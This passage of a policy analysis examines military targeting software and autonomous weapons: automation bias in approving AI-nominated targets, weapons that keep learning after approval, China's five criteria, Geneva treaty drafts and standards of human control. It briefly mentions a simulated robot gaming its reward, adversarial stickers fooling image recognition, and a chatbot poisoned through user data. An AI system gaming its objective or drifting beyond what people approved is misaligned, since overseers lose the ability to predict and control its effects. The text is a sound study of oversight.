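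So soldiers do not automatically obey software, and training and design can probably make a difference. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about how an officer would behave in the third week of a war. In the robot and aircraft tasks, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone approving nominations sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones, presumably because they stop checking. Both differences suggest that the aircraft studies understate deference in a real headquarters. The aircraft tasks also did not test whether people would think to look for something the software had missed, such as a school beside the target.

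### The approver who has a few seconds

Suppose software searches drone video of a valley for rocket launchers and proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets, of which 950 are launchers. An officer sees a picture, a position and a score for each vehicle. If *N* is the number of proposals, *p* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the officer catches, the officer approves *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) wrong targets. That is 50 if the officer approves everything and 25 if the officer catches half of the mistakes.

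Reviewing all thousand targets takes the officer under three hours at ten seconds each, but about a week of working around the clock at ten minutes each. A commander who bought the software for its speed will feel pressure to shorten the review, which is supposed to catch mistakes.

A human still selects the target only if the officer's decision depends on what the target is. If the officer would have approved whatever vehicle appeared in the picture, the software selected it and the officer only gave the order. Blanchard and Bruun call support software used this way a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with only nominal oversight from its operator.

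The order is still a human act for which the officer must answer, but someone can be responsible for a check without having carried it out. A customs officer who waves every lorry through is responsible for the border but has inspected nothing. It would also be unfair to put all the blame on the officer who gave the order if a superior set the pace of approvals. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that procedures calling for too much trust in an algorithm can cause harm even if no individual is biased.

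The number of seconds an officer spends on a proposal is a poor measure of the review by itself. Five seconds may be enough to see that a supposed launcher is a combine harvester, but not to judge whether a man whose phone records resemble a fighter's is a fighter, because nothing in his photograph would settle it. More time helps only if the officer has something to check the proposal against. An hour spent reading summaries that the same program wrote from the same data may make the officer more confident without providing new evidence. A quick approval can be sound if analysts have already spent a day on the target, as they did with the launcher in the barn.

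### Which rules should cover the software?

International discussion focused on autonomous weapons until about 2023. Since then, according to SIPRI, reports from Gaza and Ukraine have drawn policymakers' attention to support software as well.

Some campaigners want rules that cover the whole targeting cycle. PAX's *When Algorithms Go to War*, a joint appeal with Privacy International, asks states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and, in the meantime, to suspend the use of AI for force, including in decision support. The best argument for going this far is the engineer's divided weapon, because a treaty limited to weapons would reward governments for adding an approval button. Blanchard and Bruun also see a practical advantage, because delegates in Geneva have spent a decade studying how people work with targeting machines.

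They also acknowledge that support software does so many jobs that negotiators in Geneva would have to choose a few or take on too many to handle well. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search would hardly apply to a program in a headquarters. A general suspension could also stop useful tools, such as software that maps hospitals and power lines to improve estimates of civilian harm. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, military ethicists disagree about whether such AI tools will do more good than harm.

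A second option is to apply the weapons rules only to weapons and address support software separately. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider this, though they think the evidence could justify any of the main approaches. A separate process could take up subjects largely neglected in the weapons talks, such as mass surveillance and human rights law. It would need time and new expertise, and its rules might contradict the weapons rules. The same Patriot battery could also move from one regime to the other within a day.

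Others would rely on existing law, perhaps with better training. IHL already binds the person who approves a strike. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and the ICRC argues that this includes support software that is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a US-led political declaration that calls for training against automation bias, and the results from West Point give some support to such training. But lawyers have not settled how far an approver may rely on a machine's score, and outsiders can seldom find out how much checking the approver did.

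The reasoning behind the functional test applies to software that nominates targets, because such software can in practice determine who is attacked, but it does not apply to every program that sorts intelligence. Negotiators could cover target-nominating software without adding decision support to the definition, by stating when an approval counts as human intervention. If approving every nominated target did not count, a missile and the software that supplies its targets would together identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and the existing definition would already cover them.

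## Weapons that go on learning after approval or launch

An officer who approves a target profile, or a government lawyer who approves a new weapon, approves the system as it is on that day. Unlike ordinary software, software that keeps learning from data may change afterwards, so the weapon that strikes can differ from the one that people tested and approved.

### Four kinds of learning

Machine learning usually has two phases, as the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains. In training, the software builds a model from examples that developers give it. In deployment, it applies that model to new data. Developers of civilian systems mostly stop the training before deployment, because systems that do both at once make more errors and fail more often. Some software still learns while in use, which engineers call online learning. For weapons, it helps to separate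 four cases.

| Case | What changes, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Engineers train the model and lock it before anyone uses the weapon | In service |
| Retrained between missions | Engineers add new data and load a new version before the next launch | Probably in service wherever armed forces use learned recognition, since enemies change their equipment and camouflage |
| Adapting | The weapon changes its own model during the mission | A research subject; no weapon in service is publicly known to choose targets this way |
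| Self-evolving | The weapon changes its own goals or gives itself new functions | No known weapon |

Many weapons are not in the table because they do not learn. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons in service in 2019 generally followed simple rules that their designers had fixed. The Phalanx is one example. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, is newer and recognises targets with software that engineers trained beforehand.

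Adaptation can be useful in a weapon. A model that learned to recognise rocket launchers from summer photographs, for example, may miss them in snow. Test-time adaptation, a set of methods from computer-vision research, lets a model adjust to such conditions while it is in use. But nobody labels the new images during deployment, so the software typically treats its own high-confidence predictions as correct and learns from them, and one early mistake can lead to more. A loitering munition has especially little chance to correct such mistakes, because it is destroyed in its only attack and gets no report of what it hit. Engineers can limit the drift by periodically resetting the model to its tested state.

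*Self-learning* means that a system changes its own behaviour in response to data, including data it receives after deployment. An adapting weapon clearly fits this definition. A weapon that engineers retrain between missions fits it only loosely, since people decide when the model changes and can test the result. *Self-evolution*, a narrower idea from China's proposals, means that a weapon learns from its environment and extends its functions beyond human expectations. A munition that gets better at spotting launchers under snow has learned, but it has gained no new function. If it began to attack fuel lorries because launchers often park near them, it would have evolved in the Chinese sense.

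Software can behave in ways its developers did not expect, even when its goal stays the same. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. The robot learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows. Because this happened in a simulation, the developers could see the result and decide what to do about it. They would not have that chance if a munition found an equally odd solution during a mission.

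### China's five criteria

China has given self-evolution a formal place in the Geneva talks. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

1. *Lethality.* The weapon carries a sufficient lethal charge and has the means to kill.
2. *Autonomy.* No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
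3. *Impossibility of termination.* Once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. *Indiscriminate killing.* The weapon kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
5. *Evolution.* The weapon learns by itself through interaction with its environment, and expands its functions and capabilities to a degree that exceeds human expectations.

China had presented nearly the same list in April 2018, but as a definition of all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon without the five characteristics did not count as one. In 2022 the list described only the worst kind, and China suggested a treaty banning weapons that have all five. Other autonomous weapons would be "acceptable" if they always remained under human control, people could suspend them at any time, and they complied with IHL.

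Critics object mainly to the word "all". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum calls the position comfortable and low-risk for Beijing, because the cumulative test leaves out many weapons that China is developing. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) made the point soon after the list appeared. A highly autonomous weapon falls outside the test if a person has even a limited role, if it can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or if it has a way to shut down after a malfunction.

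No army would want a weapon that met all five criteria, because it would attack its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's and nobody could call it back. China's own armed forces would be unlikely to want one. According to Kania, central control is so important in their command culture that they hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. She mentions a Chinese chatbot that its operators took offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

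An old-fashioned anti-personnel mine arguably meets the first four criteria: it can kill, it works without human involvement once buried, nobody can switch it off from a distance, and it explodes under whoever steps on it. But it does not learn, as the fifth requires, so it would not be an unacceptable autonomous weapon under the cumulative test, even though most states have banned such mines by treaty for being indiscriminate.

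China gives several reasons for drawing the line so narrowly. In its 2022 paper, it describes a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy in some links does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate. It therefore argues that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and even restrict peaceful uses of the technology. China also warns that extending the talks to every dual-use technology will produce more disagreement and perhaps no result. It proposes following the model of the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which banned one kind of weapon.

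These are fair arguments against banning autonomy in general, but they do not justify requiring all five criteria together. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is no more acceptable because someone can switch it off afterwards. The laser protocol is not a close parallel either, since armed forces had been developing lasers that could blind people and had some reason to want them.

On a more generous reading, China never meant the ban to be the main restriction. The human control it expects of acceptable weapons would, if enforced, restrict far more weapons than the ban would. But the 2022 paper lets each country decide on its own measures. It also leaves a weapon that nobody can stop, but that does not learn, in neither category. Such a weapon fails the requirement that people can always suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it does not meet the cumulative test for unacceptable weapons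 either. The paper does say that the list is not exhaustive, and it invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

Such criteria are most necessary for evolution, because "human expectations" could mean those of the engineer, the commander or the soldier who launches the weapon. An engineer who has read about the robot walking on its elbows expects a learning system to behave in unplanned ways. A manufacturer could write in the manual that the weapon may develop new behaviour, and then argue that nothing it does exceeds expectations.

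China has said less about the criteria recently. In an October 2025 statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China supported a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states have agreed on a working characterisation and on what the rules should cover. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, supports the Geneva talks in general terms but does not repeat the five points. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the Chinese delegate welcomed the expert group's report and hoped for a new mandate that all could accept.

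China joined the consensus on that report and so accepted a description of LAWS that does not require a weapon to evolve, kill indiscriminately or be impossible to stop. The description also covers lawful weapons, so accepting it does not show that China has changed its mind about what to prohibit. The Lieber Institute article found that the cumulative threshold remained unchanged through the 2025 sessions.

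### Ten launchers and 990 lorries

Weapons that adapt a little are a more realistic worry than weapons that evolve. Suppose a force sends a loitering munition to search a district that contains 10 rocket launchers and 990 lorries. In tests, its software flagged 95 per cent of launchers and 0.5 per cent of lorries. In the district it should therefore flag about 9.5 launchers and 5 lorries, so roughly 66 per cent of the flagged objects would be launchers. A commander, advised by a lawyer, considers the risk to the lorries and allows the munition to attack what it flags.

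The enemy starts covering its launchers with tarpaulins, and the software adapts by accepting long, covered shapes that it would previously have rejected. It now flags 99 per cent of launchers, an improvement, but also 2 per cent of lorries, because some carry pipes or timber under a cover. It therefore flags about 9.9 launchers and 19.8 lorries, and launchers fall to about 33 per cent of the flagged objects.

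The order is still to attack rocket launchers, but the target profile, meaning the features that count as a launcher, is no longer the one the commander approved. The commander might have accepted a weapon that is right two times in three but refused one that is right only one time in three. The weapon adapted without the commander deciding whether that change was acceptable.

The earlier tests no longer help either, because they were accurate for software that the munition has stopped using. If the force launched fifty munitions with the same profile and each adapted to its sensor data, there could be fifty different profiles by evening, all untested. Legal review has the same weakness. If lawyers approved the weapon because it flagged only one lorry in 200, their approval does not cover the weapon once it flags one in 50.

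When a weapon goes on learning, the person who launches it mainly loses the ability to foresee what will happen. The ICRC distinguishes two kinds of predictability. A weapon is predictable in the narrow sense if people know how it works and carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they know what will happen when they use it. A landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it explodes under anything heavy enough, but unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. Reliability is different from predictability, since a mine may explode every time and still kill the wrong person.

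Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, because even the developers may not know what the model has learned. This is true even of a frozen model, but developers can measure its error rate and expect that rate to hold in similar conditions. Once the model adapts, the measured rate goes out of date.

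An enemy can exploit a weapon that goes on learning. The ICRC cites experiments in which a few small stickers on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed-limit sign. Such a trick works on a frozen model only while the disguise is in view, but it may also affect the later decisions of a model that learns from what it sees. The ICRC illustrates online learning with a chatbot that soon began expressing extremist views because users supplied the data it learned from. An army that knew how a munition adapted could drive disguised lorries beneath it until the software could no longer tell lorries from launchers.

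### Does it matter which function learns?

The reasoning behind the functional test implies that learning should matter only when it affects how a weapon chooses or attacks targets. China's 2022 paper takes this view of autonomy in general and gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy that raises no humanitarian concern. Much learning does seem harmless. For example, a munition that learns to save fuel in a headwind will attack the same objects as before.

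A munition that learns only how to navigate can make more mistakes even if its recognition software stays frozen. Suppose it learns to choose routes that give its camera more vehicles to examine. It starts following the main road, where it passes five times as many lorries and the same ten launchers. The software's error rate is still exactly what testers measured, but it now mistakes about five times as many lorries for launchers. The table compares this case with the earlier ones and with one in which nothing learns and the enemy withdraws most of its launchers.

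| What has changed | Launchers and lorries seen | Launchers and lorries flagged | Share of launchers among flagged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 990 | 9.5 and 5 | 66% |
| Target recognition | 10 and 990 | 9.9 and 19.8 | 33% |
| The route | 10 and 4,950 | 9.5 and 24.8 | 28% |
| The enemy withdraws nine launchers | 1 and 990 | 0.95 and 5 | 16% |

In these figures, learned navigation does slightly more damage than learned recognition. A rule that forbade learning only in the critical functions, and treated navigation as outside them, would permit the more damaging of the two. This is a reason to apply the functional test by effect, not to abandon it. A reviewer would ask whether the learning can change which objects the weapon is likely to attack. Learning in the engine control cannot change this, but learning in the route planner can, unless people have confined the munition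 to an area where they have already assessed the traffic.

The worst result comes when the launchers are withdrawn, even though the software is exactly what the testers approved. Freezing the model does not stop the district from changing. According to the ICRC, a machine that works predictably in one environment may stop doing so when the environment changes. So a commander using a weapon with a frozen model has to ask whether the conditions under which it was tested and approved still hold.

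### The clauses on learning in Geneva

Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states were to ensure that a weapon's mission parameters could not "significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause expressly included changes through real-time machine learning.

The clause applies only to significant changes to mission parameters, so it falls short of a ban on learning in flight. The area, the duration and the type of target are obviously parameters, but it is less clear whether the features by which the software recognises a target are too. In the example, the parameter "rocket launchers" never changed, and a government could argue that the munition only got better at finding them. On that reading, the clause would miss the most likely kind of harmful learning. A better reading is that the target profile is itself a mission parameter, since it determines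 what the weapon attacks, and that a fourfold increase in flagged lorries is significant. The drafters could have prevented the argument by mentioning target profiles.

A separate clause covered changes that people make, such as retraining between missions. Under it, states should review modifications that have a significant impact on identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's "anticipated effects". A new learned route planner might leave all three functions unchanged and still need a review for its anticipated effects, because it changes what the weapon is likely to hit.

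An earlier draft had gone further, calling for effects that were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The December version dropped this sentence, and Human Rights Watch, a research and campaign organisation, asked for its return because it considered those qualities essential to meaningful control. Some of the language evidently came back, because on 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability in the chair's latest draft. Those safeguards were gone two days later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development. In it, the organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for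 weakening the text.

The clause on mission parameters seems to have survived in some form. In the draft of 3 September, the chair replaced words like "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. The next day, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) to still allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within human-authorised mission parameters. Navigation is a reasonable exception if those parameters include a tightly limited area. Self-protection is harder to accept without limits, because the weapon may have to identify its attacker and use force.

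The loss of the predictability language matters more for learning weapons than for others. According to a United Nations transcript of the review conference's preparatory meeting, the chair told delegates later in September that the report's measures against risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. If governments take that requirement seriously, it meets much of the same need, since nobody can understand the likely effects of a profile that does not yet exist. But someone might understand that a weapon will adapt and still be unable to estimate how many lorries it will flag, which is the problem the deleted words addressed.

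### Which remedy works?

The simplest remedy is to ban all learning after activation. Engineers could enforce the ban by locking the model and checking just before launch that the software's digital fingerprint matches the tested version's. The rule is easy to understand, and a commander would know which version was flying. It would have prevented both the adaptation to tarpaulins and the learned route.

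A ban on learning after approval may leave a weapon performing badly in conditions its developers did not foresee. If snow made the frozen software flag 5 per cent of civilian lorries as targets, while an adapting version flagged only 1 per cent, the ban would put more civilians at risk. This objection is sound if the force insists on launching, but the force could instead keep the weapon on the ground until engineers have retrained and tested it for snow, just as a pilot keeps an aircraft on the ground if it is not cleared for icy weather. The objection is stronger for defensive weapons that have to work in all conditions, although those mostly fire at missiles, which carry no civilians.

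Freezing only the target profile would let a munition go on learning how to fly. This is harder to carry out than a full ban on learning, although it seems the natural remedy under a functional test. The Harpy's profile is a library of radar signals, which engineers can lock while leaving the rest alone. A neural network has no separate file listing the features of a launcher. Its profile consists of the whole recognition model and the score that counts as a match, so engineers would have to freeze both. They would also have to fix the search area, or the munition could learn to search along the main road.

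Neither kind of freeze deals with retraining between missions. A munition that stays frozen during each twenty-minute flight but gets a new model every night can change as much in a month as one that adapts in the air. The remedy is to test and review the weapon again after each change. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to test and evaluate a system again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates, to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

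The protection this gives depends on the test. Suppose testers use equal numbers of launchers and lorries, a common way to test a classifier. The old version would get 97.25 per cent of its answers right and the adapted version 98.5 per cent, because the gain on launchers is larger than the loss on lorries. The adapted software would score higher even though its launcher identifications in the district had gone from mostly right to mostly wrong. Testers have to measure false alarms separately and weight them by the traffic the weapon will encounter.

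The test also has to be large enough to reveal a change. If the adapted software examines 100 lorries, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it will flag none or only one, which would look much like the old version. With 1,000 lorries, the old version would be expected to flag 5 and the adapted version 20, a difference that is easy to see. An army could run such a test overnight on stored pictures, but not in a munition that has just adapted in flight. The ICRC adds that nobody can test every situation a weapon may meet, or even know what proportion of the possible outcomes the tests have covered, and that simulations may leave out factors that turn out to matter.

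Legal review is slower still. If lawyers had to study every nightly version from the beginning, they would soon either block the updates or approve them unread. As a workable compromise, they could set limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of false alarms on a test set hidden from the developers, and review the weapon again only when a version exceeds those limits or when the weapon is given a new kind of target or a new area. Testers would then do most of the nightly work, using pass criteria set by the lawyers.

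The ICRC proposes a prohibition based on effects rather than learning. Since 2021 it has asked states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The December 2025 draft contained a similar prohibition on using a LAWS if people cannot foresee its effects and keep them within the limits IHL sets for that situation. Such a rule covers more than a freeze on learning does. It applies to the learned route and to the munition that flies on after the launchers have left, and it can apply to a frozen model that nobody understands.

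Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, and it is hard to decide how much unpredictability is too much. The ICRC recognised this problem in its discussion of self-driving cars, where it asked whether 94 per cent confidence that an object is a pedestrian is good enough or the figure should be 99.9, and how anyone could verify it. Two honest commanders may disagree about whether a weapon's effects are "sufficiently" predictable, but either can find out within seconds whether its model has changed since its last test.

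In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements already in the draft and add two more: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Both would reduce the harm a learning weapon could do, but they would not have protected the lorries, because the munition was nominally attacking only rocket launchers, which are military by nature.

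For weapons that attack in places where civilians live, the stronger case is for freezing learning during the mission and testing every new version before it flies. The ICRC's standard is then most useful for judging whether the district still resembles the one in the tests, which a freeze cannot ensure. Adaptation in flight is easier to defend for a weapon at sea that meets only missiles, or for functions that cannot affect what the weapon attacks. A developer who wants to allow more adaptation than that should have to show, using traffic from the actual district, that the adapting version flags fewer lorries than the frozen one, and that it still does so after an enemy has tried to mislead it.

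## Requiring human control over target selection and attack

A ban on learning in flight would keep a weapon close to what people approved. A much broader proposal would require human control over the critical functions themselves, and in 2018 three governments asked for a treaty to do this.

### The 2018 proposal

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW parties negotiate a binding treaty to guarantee "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of LAWS. Their wording, quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control*, does not list the functions, define "meaningful" or specify when people must exercise control. The three governments could leave these details to the negotiators because they were proposing a mandate, not a finished treaty.

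A strict demand for human control over selecting and engaging targets is puzzling when applied to autonomous weapons, because a weapon that met it would no longer be autonomous. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 11*, most states in 2018 avoided this problem by defining fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control, so the treaty would prevent such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) accordingly told the meeting that the requirement was "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control".

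Under the functional definition, the same requirement regulates autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, yet its crew arguably controls its critical functions by deciding where, when and against what the gun may fire. How strict the requirement is depends on what counts as control. Human Rights Watch's equation also works better for uses than for weapons. A Patriot battery may be under human control in manual mode but not in auto-fire mode, so a duty to ensure control could forbid the use of auto-fire mode without taking the battery out of service.

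France and Germany wanted only a political declaration instead. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those who thought it too early for any concrete measure, according to PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019). The 88 states at the meeting did not reach consensus and recommended more talks.

The demand for a treaty nevertheless gained support. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) found that a majority of CCW parties agreed that one was needed. In a working paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) declared that a larger group, including Austria and Chile, was ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states holding that position grew from 42 to more than 70 within a year. By the middle of the November 2026 conference,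 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The states that endorsed the rolling text endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a more flexible phrase than the 2018 wording, so these figures do not measure support for the earlier wording. Austria and Belgium would have preferred to keep "meaningful", and the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, still used it.

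### Three standards

Article 36, a British disarmament group, introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derive the concept from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

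Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements that would make control meaningful:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting.
3. A person judges and acts in time, and can intervene in time.
4. Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

The American standard, set by Directive 3000.09, is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government considers "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The government also holds that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who carefully decides to launch a loitering munition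 has exercised judgment even if nobody can influence the munition afterwards. *The End of the Loop*, by the American military lawyer DiNapoli (2026), argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control instead.

The compromise wording in the Geneva drafts was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025), Brazil's delegate calls it an elegant way to recognise that the control required varies with the weapon, the environment and the mission. Britain defined judgement as the ability to make a decision, such as where and when to use a weapon, and control as the means of intervening and of limiting the weapon's effects. South Africa instead reserved "control" for direct involvement throughout targeting.

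| Standard | What it requires | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | An informed person who can judge and intervene in time, using predictable technology | Attacks that nobody controls, and attacks that a person approves without understanding them |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Designs that leave room for commanders and operators to judge the use of force | Designs that leave no such room; no type of autonomous weapon as such |
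| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Enough judgement and control, in the particular setting, to comply with IHL | Uses without that degree of control; no type of autonomous weapon as such |

Only Article 36's standard expressly rules out having an officer spend five seconds on each target that software proposes and approve them all. The American standard could also exclude this practice, but someone would first have to decide that five seconds of attention was not an appropriate level of judgement.

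The Geneva standard weakened over successive drafts. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version expressly prohibited using LAWS that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS instead required such judgement and control, alongside prohibitions that largely repeated IHL. By Human Rights Watch's reasoning, the two approaches should be equivalent, but a commander can more easily argue about whether they have met a flexible requirement than about whether a ban applies.

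At the final session the chair reversed the order of the nouns, making the phrase "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because it thought the old order suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Norway was very sceptical of the change and considered the old phrase a major concession already. Pakistan warned that describing only the judgement as "human" would suggest that a machine could control itself. The same draft partly addressed Pakistan's concern because, according to a United Nations transcript, it stated that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. The chair used the new order when he presented the adopted report at the United Nations.

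### How people would exercise control

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, offer the most useful account of what control means in practice. Their study, a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC, starts from the user's uncertainty about exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit, when and where. Three kinds of measure can make up for this:

- *Limits on use* restrict the weapon's targets, task, area, duration and effects, and provide ways to switch it off or make it fail safely.
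- *Control of the environment* means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping them out while it operates.
- *Human-machine interaction* lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that users need a combination of these measures that gives them reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in an attack and the ability to limit those effects as IHL requires. The same requirement applies to a simple gun and to one that uses a neural network.

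Each limit addresses a different way an attack can go wrong. A limit on target types reduces the chance that a target has changed status by the time of the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A tank does not switch between military and civilian use in this way. Limits on area and duration keep the weapon within the place and period that a person has assessed.

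A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm that a mistake in the target profile can cause. Suppose a force launches fifty anti-radar munitions whose signal library wrongly includes a civilian airport's radar. If the force needs new authorisation after every three attacks, and someone reviews the results before granting it, the error can cause at most three wrong strikes before a person has a chance to notice it.

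In 2026 the chair's suggestions covered the number of attacks only under the broader term "scale of operation". The ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others wanted an explicit reference restored, and Norway called reauthorisation after a set number of engagements a very practical safeguard.

None of this helps much if the operator does not understand the weapon. An operator who does not know that the munition's target library includes the airport's radar has no reason to keep the munition away from the airport. The operator must know what is meant to trigger an attack, what else might trigger one and what the weapon does when it loses contact, but does not need to follow every calculation.

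A Harpy-like munition needs very different measures over a town than over an empty sea, even though its target in both places is an air-defence radar, which is military by nature.

| Measure | Empty sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Radars on enemy warships | Radars on military lorries, perhaps parked beside flats |
| Area | A large box away from shipping lanes | A few streets that staff have just surveyed |
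| Duration | Possibly hours, if patrols find no other traffic | Minutes, because the streets can fill |
| Number of attacks | Several, if a group of warships is present | One, followed by a new human decision |
| Environment | Warnings to shipping and a watch on the edges of the box | Evacuation, which an attacker can seldom arrange |
| Supervision | Useful if a ship strays into the box | A live picture and the power to abort the dive |

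If the warhead endangers anyone within 50 metres, that circle contains about 39 people on average in a town with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre. At sea it contains only the warship's crew. The limit on target types may provide most of the protection civilians need at sea, but in the town the munition can hit the right radar and still kill dozens of civilians. Someone therefore has to know who is near that radar, and the user who chose the streets an hour earlier may no longer know.

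Ireland made the same distinction in May 2025, suggesting that weapons on the open sea might need less direct control than weapons in towns. Human Rights Watch replied that weapons spread and people misuse them, so a munition developed for the sea may not stay there. In its view, the level of control should determine whether a setting is appropriate, "not the other way around". The risk of spread is a good reason to be careful about selling such a munition. It is a weaker objection to Ireland's test for an attack, because a commander who cannot provide the control a town requires would have to keep the munition out of the town.

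Delegations agreed less about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for any autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to describe them as measures that control "can include, where appropriate". Norway liked the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but that wording would leave a commander unsure what to do.

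Even compulsory measures would forbid little without numerical limits. The ICRC acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or duration, so a government could let a munition search 10,000 square kilometres for three days and still have limited both.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose more definite rules, in which the "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets the control required. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects a target that a person must approve. At the fourth, a person can only override the machine, and at the fifth, the machine attacks without further human involvement. Negotiators could agree, for example, that a munition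 searching for vehicles in an inhabited town must operate at one of the first three levels. Negotiating over specific conditions like these would be easier than negotiating over what counts as "meaningful" control.

### Before the attack or during it?

In May 2025 the chair asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets. He also asked whether the phrase "context-appropriate" acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. His third question was which factors should decide how much control people need and when.

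Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects and engages a target. France emphasised programming, rules of engagement and mission limits, but thought some situations would also require more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where feasible. Russia agreed that indirect means could suffice, and wanted each state to choose which to use.

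Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. In an April 2018 statement, Stop Killer Robots had called for control over selection and engagement in each individual attack. The Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, goes further in a briefing, calling for active control, continuous or at least frequent, over every attack in the conduct of hostilities. On this view, people must also limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognise new circumstances and adjust.

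Austria questioned the chair's distinction. It held that people always need control, both in development and during engagement, and that indirect control differs from direct control in quality but not necessarily in timing. A plausible example is an operator who can recall a munition by radio but cannot steer it, since this control is indirect but lasts until the strike.

By September 2026 the argument had narrowed to a few words in Ireland's proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and would be impossible for an air-defence weapon that has seconds to respond. Norway did not think the wording implied constant control. It argued that if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a certain point, that person must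 be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

The chair's draft allowed indirect control "provided" that people had determined, from the attack's anticipated effects, that it would comply with IHL. Norway feared that a single determination before activation would then always be enough, while Israel objected that the wording might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan explained the issue most clearly by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander may study the town conscientiously, launch the munition and then see a school bus stop beside the radar. The commander has taken care but cannot protect the bus without a way to call off the attack.

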